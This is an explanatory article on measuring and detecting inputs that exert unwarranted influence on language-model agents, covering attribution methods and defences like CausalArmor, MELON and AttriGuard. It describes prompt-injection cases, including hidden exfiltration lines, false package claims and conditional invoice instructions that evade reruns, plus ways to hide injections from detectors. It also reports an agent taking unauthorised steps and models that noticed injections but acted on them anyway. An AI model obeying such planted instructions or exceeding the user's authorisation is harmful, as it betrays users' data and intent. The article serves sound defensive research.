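# Training models to notice when an input exerts outsized influence on their behaviour

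## What outsized influence means

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it will continue. Besides their users' requests, assistants built on these models read emails, web pages, search results and the output of other software. Any of this material can change what an assistant does next, and some of it has much more influence than it should. Researchers are trying to find out whether models can learn to notice and flag such inputs.

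In the usual example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email. One line of the email tells whoever reads it to forward it to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it and never writes the summary. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the user asks for a summary of the day's unread mail and a line hidden in one message tells the assistant to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker cannot type into the conversation, so they plant an instruction in material the model will read anyway.

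The email should affect the summary, since a summary that did not depend on it would be useless. The problem is that one line determined something it should not have.

### Influence and warrant

The *influence* of a part of the input is how much the model's output changes when that part is removed or altered and everything else stays the same. In the email case, we can test this by deleting the forwarding line and running the assistant again. If it now writes the summary, the line caused the forwarding. If it still forwards the message, perhaps because the user has a standing rule about invoices, the line had no influence, even if it looks suspicious.

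Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, call the answer that a model gives with some piece of information withheld a *counterfactual answer*. They draw four of these for each piece, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and they ignore whether any of the answers is correct. (Several formulas exist for turning the comparison into a number.)

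Without the second run, any claim about an input's influence is a guess. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through other software as well as answering) that took unauthorised steps after reading routine forwarded material. The material contained no attack, but it had features that tend to persuade people, such as famous names, signs that respected peers had already adopted something, and a promise of easy installation. The paper acknowledges that a single case cannot show whether these features mattered, because blander material might have led to the same steps.

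*Warranted influence* is the effect that a part of the input should have, given its content, its source and the task. No experiment can measure it, because it is a norm that developers have to choose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should treat an instruction inside a shared email or a search result as information, not as a command. Claude should not carry the instruction out, but should take into account that the email contains one. It should also trust the output of a well-established programming tool more than text from an unreliable website. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) is more general and leaves more to the model's judgment, asking for models that stay faithful to human intent and oversight in situations their instructions don't cover.

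Part of an input can legitimately affect a model's behaviour in one way but not in another. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page should determine whether Alice or Bob gets the message, but it should not cause the agent to email Carol.

*Outsized influence* is measured influence well above what is warranted. The margin allows for noise in the measurement and honest disagreement about how much influence is warranted. Too little influence, as when an assistant ignores a correction, is a different fault.

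The definition needs both halves because size alone is a poor test. The word "not" can rightly reverse an answer. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, describe a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. The transfer cannot happen without the tool's reply, so the reply has about as much influence as an input can have. All of that influence is warranted because the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied her account number.

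They then built 24 matched cases of this kind. Each case kept the permission, the action and the value fixed, and changed only the source of the value, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. A score measured how far the action relied on outside text rather than the user's own words. The harmless change of source moved this score towards the attack end in all 24 cases, whether Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma did the scoring. On average, it shifted the score more than swapping in an action the user had never authorised, though under Gemma it had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases. Unauthorised actions still scored worse overall, but the size of the score did not show whether the user had authorised an action.

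### Six cases

Negation is an easy case of large but warranted influence. If a user writes "do not send the draft", the word "not" reverses the instruction, and it should, because the instruction comes from the user. If the assistant is summarising a supplier's email that says "Do not mention the delay", it should not obey, even though the sentence has the same form.

When a user corrects the assistant about the day of their own meeting, the correction should usually change the answer a great deal, because users know their own calendars. When a user flatly contradicts the assistant on something anyone can check, such as the capital of Australia, the assistant should recheck its answer but perhaps not change it at all.

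A user's unsupported guess is a harder case because no single answer reveals the damage. Suppose the user asks a trivia question and adds "I think it's Lyon, but I'm not sure", and the model answers Lyon. Zhou and colleagues point out two possible explanations. If the model would have said Lyon anyway, the guess had no influence and the model has independently confirmed it. If the model said Lyon only because the user did, the influence is large and mostly unwarranted, and the user feels reassured without having learned anything, even if Lyon is correct.

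An instruction inside a document is like the email case. When the attack works, the instruction has a large influence, much more than is warranted. Some influence is warranted, since a good summary might well mention that the message asks its reader to forward it. Users can also deliberately give a file's author control over what happens next, for example by saying "complete the to-do list in this file". The defence proposed by He and colleagues is not meant to stop such cases.

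Suppose that adding a string of meaningless characters to the end of a request makes a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The string has a large influence and no content to justify it. This is the clearest example of outsized influence among the six cases, though even here the task matters. Alice's account number is also a string of characters that means nothing by itself, but its influence was justified because the transfer required it.

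The last case is a planted *trigger*, a word, phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour somebody built into the model during training. Its influence is large by design, but unjustified from the point of view of the user or the developer. Unlike the meaningless string, a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so nothing in the input looks wrong and the explanation lies in the model's training.

Some cases are harder to classify. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), agents chose between pairs of competing software packages, each described by its own publisher. In one pair, the better package had sixty-nine times the weekly downloads of its rival and a release fourteen months newer. The agent installed the rival, whose description falsely stated that it was the maintained successor and that work on the better package had stopped. Sentences like these succeeded in all 72 pairs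 of the main undefended test. Across thirteen other agents, they succeeded in about half of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100%.

No sentence in that experiment was an instruction, and package descriptions are meant to influence which package people choose. A true warning that a package was dead would have influenced the agent just as much, and should have. Measuring influence therefore doesn't distinguish honest claims from dishonest ones, and an agent often cannot check which kind a claim is. Louck and colleagues instead judge a claim by who makes it, so a publisher may describe its own package but not make claims about a competitor's.

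### What happens inside a model

A model breaks its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer reads and adds to a running vector at every token position, called the *residual stream*. Layers can also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how a line in the middle of an email can affect the reply. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

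A model's *activations* are all the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Its *weights* are the settings that training produced, and they stay fixed while people use the model. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the weights to change a particular behaviour. Researchers who speak of teaching a model to notice something usually mean fine-tuning.

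Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that trusted requests and untrusted documents enter a model as a single sequence of tokens and go through the same layers. This makes injection possible, because the only separation between instructions and data is one the model has learned, and it can fail.

### Scoring a detector

Two measures come up often in this research. The first, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector scores two injected emails at 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones at 0.6 and 0.1. The injected email scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC involves no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors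 but means an operator cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

*Balanced accuracy* applies when the detector's output is yes or no. It is the average of the share of positive cases the detector gets right and the share of negative cases it gets right. If 95 emails in 100 are harmless, a detector that labels every email harmless is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

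The difference matters for models that report on themselves. Zhou and colleagues asked models to name any information their answers had relied on. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini named the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, was 0.53. GPT-5.5 named the suggestion less often when it had changed the answer (55%), but also did so in only 23% of the cases where it had made no difference, for a higher balanced accuracy of 0.66.

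### Five events that are easy to confuse

"The model detected the attack" can mean several things. In the email case at least five events are possible:

1. The suspect line is present in the message.
2. The line changes the assistant's output.
3. The model represents the line internally as suspect.
4. The model tells the user about it.
5. The model resists, and carries on with the task the user set.

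A model can change its output because of an input and still resist that input. An assistant that writes the summary and adds a warning about the strange line has done both. An unchanged output does not prove resistance, because the model may not have registered the line.

A model can recognise a suspicious input internally without reporting it or resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite work from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5 internally registered some suspicious search results as a prompt injection but did not mention this in its output. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had met an injection and a *probe* (a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations) had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still acted without guarding against it. In another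 30.9%, it never discussed the risk.

Gupta and Tembey split injections into those the model obeyed and those it did not, then tested detectors on each group against the same 1,000 harmless inputs. On a larger Qwen model, a detector trained to spot the presence of an injection reached an AUROC of 0.898 on the failed attacks but only 0.637 on the successful ones. Another detector, which tracks how the model uses the outside text, did better on the successful attacks, scoring 0.949 compared with 0.691 on the failed ones. The pattern also held on a Gemma model.

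They interpret this to mean that a blatant injection is easy to recognise and therefore easy to refuse, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of suspicion and steers the answer more effectively. They call the two signals *recognition awareness* and *influence awareness*. This is plausible, but it rests on two fairly small models and one prompt format. They also acknowledge that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain part of the gap. Even so, a detector is of limited use against successful attacks if it does best on the ones that fail.

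A detector can look for outsized influence in the text of the input, the model's activations, or the model's own report. The report is the most convenient to read, but it is also the easiest to doubt. He et al. refuse to rely on it at all, because a hijacked model can produce a fluent justification for whatever the attacker made it do. This objection applies to any model that merely explains itself when asked, and a model trained to report influence would have to overcome it. None of the three sources directly shows whether the input changed the output. The most direct way to establish that is to run the model with and without the input and compare the outputs.

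## Measuring how much each part of an input matters

Researchers usually measure how much a part of the input matters by deleting it and checking how much less probable the model's original output becomes. The probability of the whole output is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. The model only has to score the existing output, without generating a new one.

### Removing one part at a time

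*Leave-one-out attribution* scores a part *s* by the drop in the logarithm of that probability:

score of *s* = ln p(output | whole input) − ln p(output | input without *s*)

Suppose the assistant forwards the message with probability 0.90 when the whole email is present and 0.02 when the injected line is removed. The line's score is ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.81. If deleting the greeting leaves the probability at 0.90, the greeting scores 0. A part scores below zero if removing it makes forwarding more likely, as removing a standing rule against forwarding mail to strangers probably would.

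The score can mislead because the logarithm measures a ratio. A line that raised the probability of an action from 0.0002 to 0.009 would also score 3.81, though the assistant would still almost never take that action. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the probability.

The answer may also depend on what counts as a part, which could be a word, a sentence or a whole document. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) scores the user's request and each tool result separately to decide when to step in against an attack. It divides each score by the number of tokens in the agent's proposed action, because differences in log-probability tend to grow with the length of the text.

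Leave-one-out scoring takes one extra pass through the model for each part of the input, which is fine for a ten-sentence email but takes a lot of compute for a long report. To speed this up, Kim and colleagues run all the removals as one batch on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They rely on earlier evidence that leave-one-out scores from small models agree well with those from models 30 times larger. But these scores only measure influence on the smaller model, so this shortcut could miss an input that affects only the larger one.

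### The same line twice

Now suppose the attacker puts the line in the email twice, and either copy is enough to bring the probability to 0.90. Deleting just one copy changes nothing, because the other is still there. Each copy therefore scores 0, although together they caused the forwarding.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this case better. The idea is to build the input up one part at a time, record how much each part adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For an input with n parts, the value of *s* is

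φ(*s*) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with *s*) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every subset R of the other parts, |R| is the number of parts in R, and v(R) is the log-probability of the output when the input contains only R. The factorials give the fraction of orderings in which exactly the parts in R come before *s*.

For simplicity, the rest of the email stays fixed and only the two copies vary. Whichever copy is added first raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, which increases its natural log by 3.81, and the other copy then adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of about 1.90.

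For comparison, a line can also be scored "on its own", by measuring how much the log-probability rises when that line is added to an email with no other injected text.

| Injected text | Leave-one-out score of each line | Score of each line on its own | Shapley value of each line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Two copies, either one sufficient | 0 | 3.81 | 1.90 |
| Two lines that work only together | 3.81 | 0 | 1.90 |

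So a leave-one-out score of 0 means that a part was unnecessary given everything else in the input, though it may still be able to influence the model. Anyone checking for dangerous inputs has to remove suspected duplicates together, or an attacker can hide a line by repeating it. Shapley values avoid this mistake, but they give the same score of 1.90 to lines that each work alone and to lines that work only as a pair. The other two columns are needed to tell these cases apart.

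Passages can be redundant without being exact copies. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), someone asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage is an injected instruction to answer "April 22, 2025", and another is a genuine announcement of the same date. Either passage alone is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out scoring may miss both.

They also measured how much redundancy matters in practice. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times at random places in long documents, split the documents into 100-word passages, and used several methods to find the passages responsible for the wrong answer. On one set of documents, averaging 11,214 words, leave-one-out scoring found 13% of the malicious passages in 192 seconds per case, and Shapley values found 55% in 456 seconds.

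Scoring each passage on its own found 77% in about four seconds. The test suits this method because each copy of the instruction was usually enough by itself. The method would do badly when a model has to combine "Alice is taller than Bob" with "Bob is taller than Charlie", because you need both sentences to compare Alice with Charlie.

Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for inputs of this size, because even 20 parts have more than a million subsets. Researchers instead sample a limited number of orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues used five in this test to keep the amount of computation close to that of their own method, though more orders would give better estimates. They also point out that averaging can dilute a score, because a fact that matters only once another fact is present adds little in the orders where it comes before that other fact.

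### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts at once, at random, and work out afterwards which deletions mattered. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep or drop each sentence of the context with probability one half, and repeat this to get a set of shortened contexts (32 is often enough).
2. Compute the probability p of the original response under each shortened context, and convert it to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear fit.
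3. Fit the log-odds with a weighted sum, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not.

The weight w_i is the influence score of sentence i. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs required then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, for which leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. Scoring a response this way still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, though the runs can be done in parallel.

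The method ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, both for prompt injections written by hand and for those produced by an optimisation program.

The weighted sum's main assumption is that effects add up, which fails when text is repeated. In the earlier example with two copies of the forwarding line, we can fit the sum without a penalty, using equal numbers of runs with both copies, only the first, only the second and neither. The fitted sum gives the two copies equal credit, as Shapley values do. But it predicts that deleting one copy lowers the chance of forwarding from about 0.98 to 0.66, when the actual chance is 0.90 with one copy or both.

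Random deletion also makes a heavily repeated instruction hard to detect. If five copies sit in five different passages, and the method drops each passage half the time, all five disappear in only one run out of 32. A batch of 32 runs has more than a one in three chance of containing no such run, and then the data contain no evidence that the instruction had any effect. In the test with five copies, Wang, Zou and colleagues used 500 runs per case for ContextCite, which found 60% of the malicious passages.

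Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues suggest holding out a few random removals and checking whether the fitted weights predict their effects, so that a user can tell when the sum describes the model poorly. They also describe a case where the method can miss a source's influence. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may barely change the second sentence's probability. Likewise, once an agent has written "I should forward this message" in its reasoning, the injected line that prompted it may look unimportant to the action that follows.

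### Gradients

A *gradient* measures how fast an output changes when someone nudges an input very slightly. Words cannot change slightly, but the vectors that represent them can. Gradient-based saliency computes how the log-probability of the output responds to small changes in each token's vector, and adds up the sizes of these responses over the part:

saliency of *s* = Σ ‖ ∂ ln p(output | input) / ∂e_t ‖₁

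Here e_t is the vector for token t, the sum runs over the tokens in *s*, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The method is fast because it scores every token with one forward pass and one backward pass, though the backward pass needs extra memory. Taking absolute values discards the direction of a token's influence, so a token that counts against the output can score as highly as one that supports it.

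The deeper problem is that a gradient measures the slope at one point, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing a line completely, and the gradient may shrink as the line's control over the output grows. Suppose we faded the forwarding line out gradually and the log-odds of forwarding fell steadily. Using the slope at the starting probability of 0.90, we would estimate that removing the line lowers the log-probability by about 0.61, but the true drop is 3.81. If the line instead pushed the probability to 0.999, the estimate would fall to about 0.01 while the true drop would rise to 3.91.

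*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives a related result for changes to a model's activations. The first-order effect on a concept's probability shrinks when the concept is already very likely or very unlikely.

In the test with five copies of an instruction, the gradient method found 4% of the malicious passages. Newer methods also compute how the gradient changes, which should help when the model's output responds nonlinearly to the input but takes much more computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds per thousand examples for inputs of 2,048 tokens, which are much shorter than the documents in that test. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut the time to 690 seconds but lowered a measure of accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54.

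### Methods for long inputs

Assistants now read inputs of tens of thousands of words, so running the model even once per paragraph is slow. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to get similar scores with less computation.

TracLLM narrows the search in rounds. It divides the input into groups, scores each group as if it were a single part, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half, and repeats until each group holds a single passage. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. The method calculates leave-one-out, Shapley and single-passage scores and uses the highest for each passage. In the test with five copies it found 77% of the malicious passages, the same as scoring each passage alone, but took 404 seconds. On poisoned question-answering databases it was slightly better than the single-passage method, finding 89% against 87% in one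 set. The main argument for spending the extra time is that TracLLM can also handle passages that work only in combination.

Other researchers avoid most reruns by using *attention*, which lets a layer bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information it takes from that token. Running the model already produces these weights, but they don't reflect influence consistently, since some heads seem to attend to irrelevant text.

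*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) learns how much weight to give each attention head by fitting one coefficient per head to the results of 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 passes in all. Scoring a new input then takes less than half the time of a forward pass. The scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a separate model to many removals from each new input, even on a Phi model for which a plain average over heads did badly.

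Repeated text causes trouble for attention too. A head's weights add up to 1, so if it scores ten tokens equally, each can get at most a tenth. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the largest weight on any important token fell as they added poisoned passages. They therefore average the scores over many random subsets of the passages, because each subset contains fewer competing copies. They also count only the tokens with the highest weights in each passage. On one question-answering dataset, their method reached 95% precision and recall in about ten seconds per case, while TracLLM reached 80% and took more than a hundred seconds.

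These results show that attention can find text that an attacker has planted, but not that an attention weight equals the effect of removing the text. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so an open model was used in place of closed models such as GPT-5. This substitution raises the same doubt as the use of a smaller model in *CausalArmor*.

The newest result, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), is an algorithm that provably estimates every leave-one-out value with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the prompt. It gives each token a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and treats the output as a function of all these variables. One backward pass gives the direct effect of each variable. The algorithm then changes all the variables at once in random directions and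 uses the resulting changes in the gradient to estimate the more complicated terms. For the few tokens whose values look hardest to estimate, it removes each token and computes the value exactly.

For an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. At ε = 0.01 this is about 215 times a constant, regardless of the prompt's length, although each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. The paper also proves that, in a standard formal model of such queries, no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

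The guarantee depends on an assumption called *stability*, which says that the complicated terms shrink quickly as more dials interact. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, showed a pattern consistent with stability on a simple retrieval task. This doesn't establish that stability holds for a frontier model reading a long record of an agent's work. And because the algorithm is a faster way to estimate leave-one-out values, it would still give both copies of the forwarding line a score close to 0.

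### What removal can and cannot show

Every method so far either removes text or tries to predict what removal would do. But removing text can also change the input in unintended ways. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence removes a fact about Charlie, but it also makes "he" refer to John. An agent's record has similar dependencies. If an email is deleted but the request to open it remains, the model's input may be unlike most of what it was trained on, and its behaviour may change for that reason alone.

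Replacing the missing text with a placeholder and blocking the model's attention to it are different interventions and may give different scores. Wang, Geng and colleagues add that output probabilities also depend on context length. The distortion is probably worst for Shapley values and ContextCite, which use inputs with half or more of the text missing.

A second difficulty is that a model can express the same decision in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is not the probability of the decision. Removing a polite sentence from the input might make the assistant write "Forwarded" instead of "I've forwarded the message", and a score based on exact wording would count this as influence. Sampling several complete answers and comparing their meaning avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which answers are randomly sampled.

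A third limit is that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. The model may have already learned the information in a passage during training. That learned information then acts like a second copy of the passage, which no experiment on the input can delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by comparing scores from a base model with scores from the same model after fine-tuning on some of the relevant material. On Llama 3 8B, the two rankings of passages agreed only weakly for all four methods tested, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also could not adapt any of the methods to distinguish passages the model had learned from passages that were new to it.

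Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they want to know whether a passage supports the answer. As a measure of influence, a low score is correct if the model would have given the same answer without the passage. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage was irrelevant or unreliable.

The influence of the current input is different from the influence of training examples, which shaped the model's weights before the conversation began. Measuring the influence of training examples by removal means retraining the model without them, or approximating that. This is the kind of influence that matters for tracing a planted trigger to its source.

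### Labels from sampled answers

A graded score is useful for ranking the parts of an input, but a model that is to learn from examples needs a definite label for each one. Zhou and colleagues get their labels by sampling. Each piece of information in their experiments points to a known answer, such as the user's guess that a city is Lyon. They record the model's answer with everything present, then count how many of the piece's four counterfactual answers (those given without it) match the answer it points to. The label follows from two thresholds:

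- The piece is *influential* if the model gave the answer it points to, and at most one of the four counterfactual answers matches that answer.
- It is *non-influential* if at least three of the four match, or if the model did not give that answer in the first place.
- Otherwise, when exactly two match, the case goes *unscored* and the researchers leave it out.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly compare answers with and without a hint. Both groups use the results to train models to report an input's influence.

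The gap between the thresholds removes some of the doubtful cases, but the rule still relies on only four samples. If a model would give the suggested answer 10% of the time without the suggestion, the rule labels an adopted suggestion influential about 95% of the time. If the model would give that answer half the time, the rule labels the suggestion influential in 31% of cases, non-influential in another 31%, and leaves the rest unscored. So when the model is undecided, the label depends partly on chance. Annotators who examined 100 errors made by a trained model questioned 8 of the influence labels.

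The definition is also deliberately narrow. If a user's wrong guess prompts the model to think again and reach the right answer, the guess is labelled non-influential because the model did not adopt it, even though the guess changed the answer. A guess that only makes the model more confident in what it was going to say is also labelled non-influential. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and state that "non-influential" means no measured change in the answer.

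Repeated text can also make the sampled label wrong. If the email contains one forwarding line, withholding it lowers the probability that the assistant forwards the message to 2%, so once the assistant has forwarded the message, the rule would almost always label the line influential. If the email contains two copies of the line, withholding either one leaves the probability at 90%, and the rule would label each copy non-influential about 95% of the time. To get the right label, whoever prepares the training data has to recognise that the two lines give the same information and withhold them together.

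## Judging whether influence exceeds what the content warrants

The forwarding line's score of 3.81 shows that it strongly influenced the model, but developers need a standard to judge whether that influence was excessive. In most work on agents, the standard is that the user's request should be the main cause of any consequential action, and retrieved material should supply only facts and details, such as Alice's account number.

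*On Task, Off Track* (2026) is slightly more permissive. It also lets outside content guide how the agent does the task, but instructions in that content cannot by themselves authorise a departure from what the user asked.

### Comparing the email with the request

CausalArmor, the defence built by Kim and colleagues, applies this standard by comparing two kinds of leave-one-out score. It works as follows:

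1. The agent proposes an action. CausalArmor runs only if the action is *privileged*, meaning that it has serious or irreversible effects (sending, writing or executing something, for example), and only if the agent has read untrusted material. Searches and reads go ahead unchecked.
2. A smaller proxy model scores the user's request and each *untrusted span*, which in practice is one tool result.
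3. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action.
4. It flags any span whose score is higher than the request's score minus a margin, τ.
5. If it flags nothing, the action goes ahead. Otherwise another model rewrites the flagged spans to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged span, and the agent then chooses its action again.

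If Δ is a leave-one-out score, U the user's request, S a span and |Y| the length of the action, the margin rule flags S when

Δ_S / |Y| > Δ_U / |Y| − τ

In the email example, the user asked only for a summary, so the request contributes little to the forwarding. Removing the request lowers the probability of forwarding from 0.90 to 0.85, which gives it a score of ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06. CausalArmor would score the email as a whole, but if nothing else in it encourages forwarding, the email gets the injected line's score of 3.81. For an action 20 tokens long, dividing by length gives 0.003 for the request and 0.19 for the email. At the default τ = 0, the rule flags the email.

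Dividing by length makes no difference at τ = 0, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor. It matters at other values of τ, where the same margin has to suit both short and long actions. Raising τ makes the rule stricter. To let this email through, an operator would have to lower τ to about −0.19.

The agent's own reasoning must be blanked out because it can preserve injected instructions after they have been removed from the input. In one test, the user told the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions in it. The notice announced a rent increase and contained an injected demand for a payment, supposedly to unlock the full document. After the cleaning model removed the demand, the agent still sent the money because its earlier reasoning mentioned the payment. With that reasoning blanked out, it looked up the scheduled rent payment instead. Averaged over all the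 tests, blanking out the reasoning reduced the rate of successful attacks from 1.75% to 0.29%.

Kim and colleagues tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which tool results contain hidden instructions. The table shows the highest attack success rate across three attack templates, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the time those tasks took compared with an undefended agent.

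| Model running the agent | Highest attack success, undefended | Highest attack success, CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

They describe the loss of useful work as small, though the two stronger models each lost six or seven percentage points. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, reduces useful work more. With it, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 77.3% of ordinary tasks and took 1.78 times as long, for about the same protection.

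DoomArena is a harder test, in which a second model plays the attacker, reading the conversation and rewriting a shop's product database as the conversation proceeds. Attacks on an undefended Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time, and CausalArmor cut this to 3.7%. With CausalArmor, Gemini completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 1.38 times as long. PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected text, let 5.6% of attacks succeed, but Gemini then completed only 55.1% of ordinary tasks.

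These results also bear on the doubt about using a small model to measure influence on a large one. Kim and colleagues tried proxies of several sizes and families with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. An attacker who knew which proxy an operator used could still tune an attack against it, so Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the proxy's identity secret or change the proxy regularly.

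### What the risk bound covers

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds at any point in a task:

Pr(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M the number of malicious privileged actions available. The other two quantities come from assumptions:

- With the cleaned spans removed entirely, the agent prefers the authorised action to every malicious one, by at least β in log-probability, where β is positive.
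- Putting the cleaned spans back helps the authorised action more than any malicious one, by at least γ, which is also positive.

Together these put every malicious action at least β + γ behind the authorised one, so each malicious action has probability at most e^−(β + γ). Adding these probabilities over all malicious actions and steps gives an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it is about 250%, which is no help because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

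The bound doesn't measure how well the margin rule detects attacks. If the rule misses an injected email, the email stays in the context and the first assumption may fail. Kim and colleagues support the assumptions by showing that agents do well on ordinary tasks and that injected text loses most of its influence after cleaning, but they don't measure β or γ for every malicious action.

M is also hard to define. In the proof, M counts malicious tools, but an agent can misuse a legitimate payment tool by entering the wrong account. If every wrong account counted as a separate malicious action, M could be so large that the bound would be useless. The bound also covers only privileged actions, so it leaves out any harm the agent does through what it writes.

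### Rerunning the agent

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent's actions by running it a second time on the same tool results without the user's request. In its place, a neutral prompt tells the agent to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If a tool call from the real run also appears in this one, it probably didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON stops the agent. The injected email would cause the forwarding in both runs.

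MELON compares the meanings of the calls, so they don't have to match word for word. It also stores calls from earlier reruns, because an agent with no user task to finish may carry out the injected instruction sooner.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. MELON checks only tool calls, and about 73% of these attacks worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

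An attacker can also write an instruction that stays inactive during the rerun. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that tells the agent to send a copy to a stranger only if the user asks to pay it. The neutral prompt never mentions payment, so the rerun shows no sign of the attack.

AttriGuard does the opposite: it keeps the request and weakens the outside material. He and colleagues call a tool call *observation-driven* if it needs influence from outside material "beyond what is warranted by" the user's task. Their ideal measure, the *control effect* of that material on a tool call c, is

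CE(c) = ln p(c) − ln p₀(c)

Here p is the probability of the call in the real context, and p₀ is its probability in an imaginary context where outside material still supplies facts but can no longer steer the agent. Comparing the two measures outsized influence better than a plain leave-one-out score does. The tool result with Alice's account number gets a very high leave-one-out score, but its control effect should be close to zero because the imaginary context still contains the number.

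Nobody can construct that context exactly, so AttriGuard has a model rewrite the outside text. The model turns structured data into plain prose and direct commands into third-person reports of what the text contains. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons given for an action. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's next step with the same request and past actions but the rewritten text. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for unrelated reasons.

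If the agent makes the same tool call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the agent doesn't use the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent to return to the task. An assistant that reads "the text states that this message should be forwarded" will probably mention the instruction in its summary without forwarding the message.

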